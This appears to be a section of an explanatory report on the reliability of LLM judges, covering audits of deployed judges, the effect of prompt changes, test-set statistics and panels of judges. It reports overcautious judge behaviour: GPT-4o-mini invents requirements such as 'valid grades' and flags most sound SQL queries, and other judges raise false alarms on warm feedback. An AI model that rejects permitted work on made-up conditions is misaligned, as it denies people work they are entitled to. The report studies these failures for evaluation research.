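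With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, RULERS agreed with human scores of student essays at a weighted kappa of 0.71, a measure that penalises large disagreements more. Asking for a score alone gave 0.46, or 0.54 after a similar adjustment to the human scale. The quotes contributed little to this gain. When Hong, Yao and colleagues removed the evidence step, kappa fell to 0.68, and on three other tasks it fell by 0.02 to 0.05. All four drops are within the margin of error. Quoted evidence makes a score easier for people to check, but may not make it much more accurate.

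### Why a consistent judge can be wrong

A program can confirm that a quotation appears in an answer, but not that it supports the score. A judge that wrongly treats Venus as the planet nearest the Sun could quote the same false claim from answer B as evidence of B's accuracy. It could do this in every run, whatever the order or labels of the answers. Its verdicts would contain no cycles, and its rationale would accurately state why it chose B.

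Mistral-Small-3.1 shows that a judge can be consistent and still agree poorly with people. When it judged coherence, only 4.1% of its groups of three formed cycles. But when Gupta and Kumar ranked the eight summarisation systems by its verdicts, the ranking had a Kendall's tau of 0.07 with the human one. The two rankings agreed on 15 of the 28 pairs of systems, about as many as expected by chance, whereas GPT-4o-mini's ranking agreed with the human one on 24.

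Removing the contradictions doesn't necessarily bring a judge's ranking closer to the human one. Gupta and Kumar reversed as few verdicts as possible to remove all cycles. Llama's ranking moved one pair closer to the human ranking, GPT-4o-mini's moved one pair further away, and the other two judges' agreement with it didn't change.

Wang and colleagues had somewhat more success by adding up the judge's probabilities for each outcome across both orders, instead of declaring a tie whenever the two orders disagreed. For Llama-3.1-70B, this reduced the share of contradictory sets of five from 15.2% to 4.4%, but raised the share of verdicts that matched the human-checked labels only from 80.4% to 81.6%.

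## Audits of judges in use: invented requirements and false alarms

An audit examines verdicts from a judge's actual work. The judge may do better or worse there than on a test, where researchers choose the answers. Audits are also the best way to find invented requirements, because researchers can plant an error in a test answer but can't easily predict which extra conditions a judge will make up.

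### How an audit works

A careful audit has five steps:

1. Draw a sample of the judge's verdicts, together with the requests and answers.
2. Have at least two people label each answer without seeing the judge's verdict or each other's labels.
3. Settle their disagreements and compare the final labels with the verdicts.
4. Read the rationale for each wrong verdict and check its claims against the request, the answer and the facts.
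5. Sort the errors into categories, and have a second person do the same independently.

Labelling has to be blind because seeing the judge's verdict can change people's minds, as it did for some graders in the MT-Bench study.

The fourth step separates errors that can lead to the same verdict. A judge might reject answer A, the good explanation of Venus, because it gives no temperatures. The user didn't ask for any, so the judge has invented a requirement. If the judge instead rejects the answer for never mentioning Mercury, it has made up a flaw, because the answer does mention Mercury. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* lists hallucination among the risks of using judges in medicine, and a made-up flaw is one form it can take.

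An audit's sample determines which errors it can find. Suppose a judge reviews 10,000 answers, of which 100 are bad. It flags 90 of the bad answers and 495 of the 9,900 good ones, so only about 15% of its flags are correct. A random sample of 200 answers would contain about two bad ones, too few to measure how often the judge catches them. A sample of 200 flagged answers would contain about 169 false alarms, but none of the ten bad answers that the judge passed. Those ten are among 9,415 passed answers, and a random sample of 200 of these would have only about a one in five chance of including any of them.

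The overall rate of agreement with a judge also depends on the mix of criteria. In *ATOD* (2026), a benchmark for assistants that carry out tasks through conversation, one researcher checked 2,880 decisions by model judges and agreed with 94.0% of them. Agreement was only 81.6% on whether an assistant's unprompted help was beneficial, but this criterion accounted for just 190 of the decisions, so it hardly affected the overall figure.

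### A judge that rejected sound database queries

*Auditing and Repairing LLM-as-Judge Failures in a Production Text-to-SQL Pipeline* (Liu, Wu and Fang, 2026) audits a judge that a company was already using. The company's system generates questions about a customer database and has three models each translate them into SQL, the standard language for database queries. If at least two models get the same result, the query moves on. Otherwise, the models debate.

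GPT-4o-mini then judges whether the query answers the question. Its input is the question, the query, a description of the database and the first ten rows of the result. Its verdicts affect both an internal tool with about 30 daily users and the data the company uses to train its own models.

The audit began when analysts noticed that the judge was rejecting plausible queries for reasons that didn't hold up. Two of the researchers labelled 234 queries, mostly ones the judge had flagged. Their published rates give these counts:

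| | Judge passed | Judge flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Sound query | 44 | 148 |
| Faulty query | 6 | 36 |

The judge flagged 148 of the 192 sound queries (77.1%) as faulty. It also flagged 36 of the 42 faulty ones, but it flagged so many queries that it would have caught most of these by chance. Its verdicts matched the labels in 34% of cases, compared with 32% expected by chance (Cohen's kappa 0.04).

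That figure comes from a sample full of disputed verdicts. The judge did better in normal use, with a kappa of 0.42 on 200 further queries that Liu and colleagues describe as a uniform random sample. Even this sample may contain more faulty queries than usual, because one of the judges they tested as a replacement flagged 20% of it but only about 10% of the larger pool. A gap that large is unlikely to be due to chance.

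The labels seem reliable. An independent annotator, who saw neither the researchers' labels nor any judge's verdicts, relabelled all 234 queries and agreed with the researchers on 95.7% of them (kappa 0.85). The paper doesn't describe the researchers' own labelling of this set as blind.

### Where the requirement came from

Most of the false alarms involved a column of customer grades. The possible values are A, B, C, D, E and z, and some entries are empty. E and z are legitimate codes for "other" and "not provided".

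When a user asks how many customers there are in each grade, a correct query returns a row for every grade, including E and z. GPT-4o-mini was given a preview with such rows, but it treated only A to D as real grades and rejected the query for including invalid ones, although the user had not asked to exclude any. Liu and colleagues call this mistake grade hallucination and attribute 98 of the 148 false alarms to it. In other cases, the judge rejected queries for not limiting the number of rows or for how they treated empty values.

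These rationales would pass a test that checks only whether the judge names something specific. The judge correctly points to the values E and z in the result, but a reader has to compare the complaint with the user's question to see the error.

In 2024, Murugadoss and colleagues found that judges apply criteria that aren't in their rubric. Liu and colleagues see grade hallucination as a special case of this behaviour. In the database audit, it also has an identifiable trigger, the result preview.

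The evidence for the exact categories is weaker. The researchers first sorted the false alarms into seven classes by searching the rationales for certain phrases. A second coder agreed with this sorting at a kappa of only 0.29, largely because it merged several of the smaller classes into one general class of invented requirements. With two classes, grade hallucination and everything else, kappa rose to 0.47.

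This second coder was GPT-4o-mini, the same model whose errors the audit was examining. It gave the same label to 68% of the cases the researchers had called grade hallucination. Both coders therefore applied that label to about 67 of the 148 false alarms, or 45%, compared with 66% in the researchers' count. The mistake was clearly common, but a person should have done the second coding.

### Fewer false alarms, more missed faults

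Liu and colleagues then tried four changes to the judge's prompt:

| Prompt for GPT-4o-mini | Kappa | Sound queries flagged | Faulty queries passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.04 | 77% | 14% |
| Reason step by step first | 0.32 | 4% | 71% |
| Define what counts as a fault | 0.33 | 11% | 58% |
| Hide the result preview | 0.37 | 7% | 60% |
| Flag only a stated condition that the query breaks | 0.23 | 7% | 74% |

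Hiding the preview worked best, correcting 93 of the 98 grade hallucinations and reducing the false alarms from 148 to about 13. But the judge now passed about 25 of the 42 faulty queries, up from six. Its verdicts matched the labels about 84% of the time, barely more than the 82% it would have reached by passing every query.

The last prompt in the table addresses invented requirements most directly, by forbidding the judge to flag anything the user didn't ask for. It nearly eliminated the false alarms but also made the judge miss three quarters of the real faults. GPT-4o-mini apparently couldn't reliably tell a good query from a bad one under any of these prompts, and the wording mainly changed how readily it objected.

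Replacing the model helped much more. The last column gives the estimated cost of judging 1,000 queries:

| Judge | Kappa, disputed sample | Kappa, random sample | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.04 | 0.42 | $0.40 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.63 | 0.67 | $1.30 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 0.72 | 0.94 | $0.10 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.71 | 0.93 | $30 |

The disputed sample exaggerates the improvement because it consists mostly of queries that GPT-4o-mini had flagged, often wrongly. Any judge that doesn't make the same mistakes will look good on it. The random sample is fairer, and the gap there is still large.

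Changing the prompt made little difference to the two best judges. Qwen's kappa on the disputed sample stayed between 0.67 and 0.79, and Opus's between 0.64 and 0.79. Both scored lowest without the preview, although the differences are within the margin of error. Information that misleads a weak judge may therefore be harmless or even useful to a strong one.

It remains unclear whether Qwen or Opus is better. Two people reviewed 96 queries where the models disagreed and sided with Qwen 57 times and with Opus 39 times, a difference that could be due to chance. The company now uses Qwen for routine work because it runs the model on its own hardware at about 1/300 of the price.

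### When the flag is right and the label is wrong

The team also ran the four judges on 106 queries that experts had written as the correct answers for BIRD, a public benchmark. The judges flagged 65 of them. Two of the researchers examined the flagged queries and found that 27 contained real errors, 16 belonged to ambiguous questions, and 22 were false alarms. In one of the errors, the question is about 2 September 1998 but the query searches for 20 August 1997. An independent annotator, working blind, confirmed 23 of the 27 errors. An audit that trusted the experts would have counted all 65 flags as mistakes by the judges.

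In its false alarms on BIRD, the judge often invented a different requirement, that a query should first prove that a value, such as a certain year, exists in the database. BIRD's column names are codes such as "A3", and fuller descriptions of the database reduced GPT-5.4-mini's rate of false alarms from 17.0% to 11.3%. In all seven cases this corrected, the judge had demanded such proof. On Spider, a benchmark whose columns have plain English names, fuller descriptions raised GPT-4o-mini's rate of false alarms from 11.0% to 15.9%.

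GPT-5.4-mini's rate also differed between sets of queries, at 17.0% on BIRD but only 4.7% on the company's own disputed queries. An audit's results therefore apply only to the combination of judge, prompt and material tested. Liu and colleagues repeat their audit whenever the database structure or model version changes.

### False alarms in a school product

*When Evaluators Cry Wolf* (Rohlfs, Vergara Bosse and colleagues, 2026) describes an audit at MagicSchool, which makes AI tools for teachers and students. The company uses 21 judges, each of which looks for one kind of fault, such as a false claim, excessive praise or a failure to respond to a student in distress. The judges run after the conversation, and analysts use their flags to decide what to change in the product. A separate system alerts teachers immediately when a student writes something worrying.

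Over six months, the judges made 2.5 million evaluations and flagged about 140,000 answers. A second model confirmed only 6% of these flags. This suggested that analysts were spending most of their time on false alarms, although the second model could have missed real faults. Once, a vendor updated the model behind the judge of factual accuracy, and the share of answers that judge passed fell from 97% to 11% in a day. It took the staff time to establish that the product had not become worse.

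False alarms can easily outnumber real faults when faults are rare. If one answer in 1,000 is faulty, a judge that wrongly flags 1% of good answers produces about ten false alarms for every real fault.

The team made three kinds of changes:

- For most kinds of fault, the judge now runs up to five times on the same answer and raises a flag only if every run finds the fault.
- Each kind of fault has its own judge model, which is Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.4 or Claude Haiku 4.5.
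- Many of the rubrics now require a fault to be unambiguous, or to dominate the answer, before the judge may flag it.

The old rubric for flattery told the judge to fail any answer with three phrases of excessive praise close together, so the judge flagged warm but useful feedback that praised a student's paragraph and then explained how to improve it. Under the new rubric, an answer fails only if it has at least five such phrases and the praise crowds out the teaching. The database judge had added a condition of its own, while the flattery judge applied a written rule that was too strict. An audit that looks only at verdicts would count both as false alarms and would not show whether to fix the judge or the rubric.

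The team measured the effect on 2,482 artificial conversations:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Flags | 4,002 | 88 |
| Real faults among them | 24 | 43 |
| Precision | 0.6% | 48.9% |

Analysts now have to read about two flags to find a real fault, where they used to read about 167.

The comparison is less exact than it looks. People checked all 88 of the later flags by hand, but the team dismissed many of the earlier ones with fixed rules, for instance when a rationale contradicted its own verdict. Those rules may have discarded some real faults, which could explain why the stricter system seems to have found more. The team also used the same conversations to choose the new settings, so precision may be lower on new conversations.

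The paper contradicts itself about the judge that checks whether an answer covers everything the user asked for. The main text describes this judge's 20 remaining flags as false, but a note to a table describes them as real. If the paper's totals are right, the note is wrong, because two other judges account for 30 of the 43 confirmed faults, and another 20 would make 50.

Rohlfs and colleagues didn't test each change separately, but their records suggest that the new rubrics mattered most. In an early trial with three of the judges, running each one three times and requiring unanimity reduced the flags by about 40%. Five judges still run only once, and one went from flagging 11.28% of the conversations to none.

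Five other judges, which check whether an assistant followed its instructions, never became precise enough to use. They had to compare each answer with a long list of instructions that differed between conversations. Liao, Nadeem and colleagues found in *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters* that judges checking a long list of rules often miss a violation they catch when checking that rule alone.

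### What a test of severe failures can guarantee

A judge that never flags anything produces no false alarms, so Rohlfs and colleagues tested whether the judges that flagged less could still detect real problems. They built 570 artificial answers with obvious, severe faults. In one case, a student mentions self-harm in an essay and the assistant comments only on the writing. All 21 judges caught every case meant for them. During development, the test also led the team to reject a new safety rubric that had passed an answer ignoring a student's distress.

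Catching every case is less conclusive when there are few cases. The number per judge ranged from 12 to 79. If a judge's true detection rate is r, it catches all n cases with probability rⁿ. The usual 95% interval extends down to the rate at which this probability is 2.5%:

lowest plausible rate = 0.025^(1/n)

When a judge catches every severe fault in a test set, the lower limit of the 95% confidence interval for its detection rate is 73.5% with 12 cases and 95.4% with 79. A judge that misses a quarter of severe faults could therefore still get a perfect score on the smallest set.

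These limits apply only to faults like those in the test, which are blatant by design. The researchers discarded borderline cases. For most kinds of fault, they also kept a case only if several model judges agreed with people that it was a failure. This rule would have excluded faults that people recognise but models tend to miss, which are the faults an audit should look for.

The rule that all runs must agree makes the choice of test cases especially important. Suppose a judge flags a blatant fault in 99% of runs and a less obvious but still serious one in 60%. If the runs are independent, a panel of five flags the first 0.99⁵ ≈ 95% of the time and the second only 0.6⁵ ≈ 8% of the time. A test made up of blatant faults would barely show the loss. Repeated runs of one model tend to agree, so the real loss is probably smaller. MagicSchool also records cases where the runs disagree, at a lower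 priority. Sampling those cases could show what the new rule misses.

The test therefore shows that the new settings still catch obvious examples of the faults the team had thought of, but not how many faults the judges miss in real conversations. Rohlfs and colleagues make the same point and say the design would be unsuitable for a system that has to block harmful answers immediately.

### When a panel of judges helps

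MagicSchool's panels repeat one model, but a panel can also combine different models. In theory, this can help a lot. If three judges are each right 80% of the time and make their mistakes independently, the majority is right in

0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 89.6%

of cases. If all three make the same mistakes, the majority is right only 80% of the time, and the second and third judges add nothing but cost.

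The gain also depends on the judges being about equally good. Liu and colleagues combined GPT-4o-mini with GPT-5.4-mini. The two disagreed on 154 of the 234 disputed queries, and GPT-5.4-mini was right on 142 of those 154. Kappa was 0.63 for GPT-5.4-mini alone, 0.57 when the panel flagged a query only if both judges did, and 0.07 when one judge's flag was enough.

GPT-5.4-mini and Qwen disagreed on only 19 queries, and the split was 12 to 7. A majority vote of these two and Claude Opus 4.7 had a kappa of 0.73, hardly better than the 0.72 for Qwen alone. The panel was more useful for deciding which queries to send to a person. All three judges agreed on 89.7% of the queries, and kappa on those was 0.79. People would label the other 10%, about 24 queries. The higher kappa comes from leaving out the hard cases, so it isn't comparable with the scores of judges that decided every query. Adding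 GPT-4o-mini to the panel raised kappa to 0.83 but left 71% of the queries for people.

Before a judge is added, Liu and colleagues recommend checking how often each judge is right when the two disagree. A lopsided split means that one judge is worse, while a more even split suggests that the disagreements are hard cases. This requires human labels only for the disputed cases.

However, labelling only the disputed cases can't reveal errors that the judges share, and these can be common. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) studied Jev, a model that returns a probability for each permitted answer but writes no rationale. The study took Jev's 12 most confident errors from each of seven collections of rated texts, including essays, dialogues and assistants' replies. It compared these 84 errors with the verdicts of three ordinary judges: GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini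 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. Of the 252 verdicts, 242 (96.0%) repeated Jev's wrong answer.

Some repetition is normal because judges can share a tendency, such as rating too strictly. Rao and Callison-Burch therefore calculated how often each judge gave the same wrong rating to other texts with the same criterion and human rating. From these rates, they expected 50.3% of the verdicts to repeat the error if the judges' mistakes were otherwise independent. More expensive models from the same three companies repeated 94.8%. The three judges repeated 86.5% of the most confident errors made by Perplexity's Decider, a second model of Jev's type.

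Not all of these were clearly errors. In the collections with several human raters per text, the raters disagreed with one another on 62 of Jev's 72 most confident errors. The 96% also covers only Jev's most confident errors, and the judges shared fewer of the others. But a panel most needs to catch the confident errors, and no combination of the judges' verdicts was significantly more accurate than the best single judge. Sending only Jev's uncertain verdicts to one of the three judges saved money, but it improved on the best single judge by at most 2.7 percentage points.

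*When LLM judges agree, should we believe them?* (Podkopaev, 2026) proposes giving less weight to judges whose outputs are highly correlated, which should stop several similar models from outvoting a different one. But accurate judges also agree, because they are all right, so it is safer to measure how often judges make the same errors on labelled cases.

Apollo Research (2026) planted failures in records of AI coding sessions, had several models score how severe they were, and found that combining different judges worked better than sampling one judge repeatedly. Gemini 2.5 Flash gave more severe scores than Claude Sonnet and Opus, and averaging over several models can even out such differences. MagicSchool considered using panels of different models but decided that the gain it could measure didn't justify the extra complexity.

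### Matching the voting rule to the error

MagicSchool counts a fault only if every run finds it, because its judges flagged too many. With a judge that flags too few, the same rule would miss even more. In *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025), GPT-4o graded models' written answers to a Polish legal exam. Although it had the grading criteria and the correct legal analysis, it gave higher scores than the official examiners throughout. It largely overlooked the legal and logical weaknesses that the examiners described, and it hardly distinguished the best answers from much worse ones.

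When judges are lenient, a panel can use a minority veto, which rejects an answer if even a few judges object. *LLM-As-a-Judge Bias*, from AICET, a research group at the National University of Singapore, tested this method among others. Its 14 models recognised valid feedback more than 96% of the time but were worse at catching invalid feedback, so the researchers describe them as too agreeable.

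Suppose each of three independent judges catches 50% of bad answers and wrongly flags 5% of good ones. If one objection is enough to reject an answer, the panel catches 1 − 0.5³ = 87.5% of the bad answers and wrongly flags 1 − 0.95³ = 14% of the good ones. If all three must object, it catches 12.5% of the bad answers and wrongly flags almost none of the good ones. A team therefore needs to know whether its judges more often miss bad answers or wrongly flag good ones before it decides how many objections to require, and it can't learn this from how often the judges agree with one another.

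### Google's advice on auditing judges

In October 2026, Google published guidance on auditing judges, which Lagonsin (2026), in *Google warns LLM judges are biased & unreliable*, summarises. It has three parts:

- **Stability:** Run the judge several times on the same answer. Large swings in the score suggest that the rubric is ambiguous.
- **Agreement with people:** Compare the verdicts with those of human experts, using a measure that corrects for chance.
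- **Several judges:** Use a separate judge for each criterion to reduce the halo effect. Also run at least two different models on the same answers and look for differences.

The database audit suggests that the second part matters most, because a judge that always objects to the grade E would pass the stability check. A second model would have exposed this mistake, because Qwen and Opus rarely made it. According to Lagonsin, Google says that comparing models can reveal a decline in verdict quality without immediate human review. Such comparisons reveal only errors the models don't share, and Rao and Callison-Burch's results suggest that people should also check some cases where the judges agree.

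Google's Chrome for Developers guide *Set up a basic judge model (part 2)* recommends a set of 30 to 50 answers that people have rated. Part 1 tells developers to revise the prompt until the judge's verdicts consistently match the human ones, and then to test it on new inputs. The new inputs are essential because a prompt revised repeatedly on the same 50 answers may fit only those 50.

A set of 50 answers can expose a judge that performs as badly as GPT-4o-mini did on the disputed queries, but it can't show that a judge is good. If ten of the 50 answers are bad and the judge catches all ten, its true detection rate could still be as low as 69%, by the formula used for MagicSchool's severe failures. Small sets work best as a first check, followed by larger samples of both flagged and passed answers once the judge is in use.
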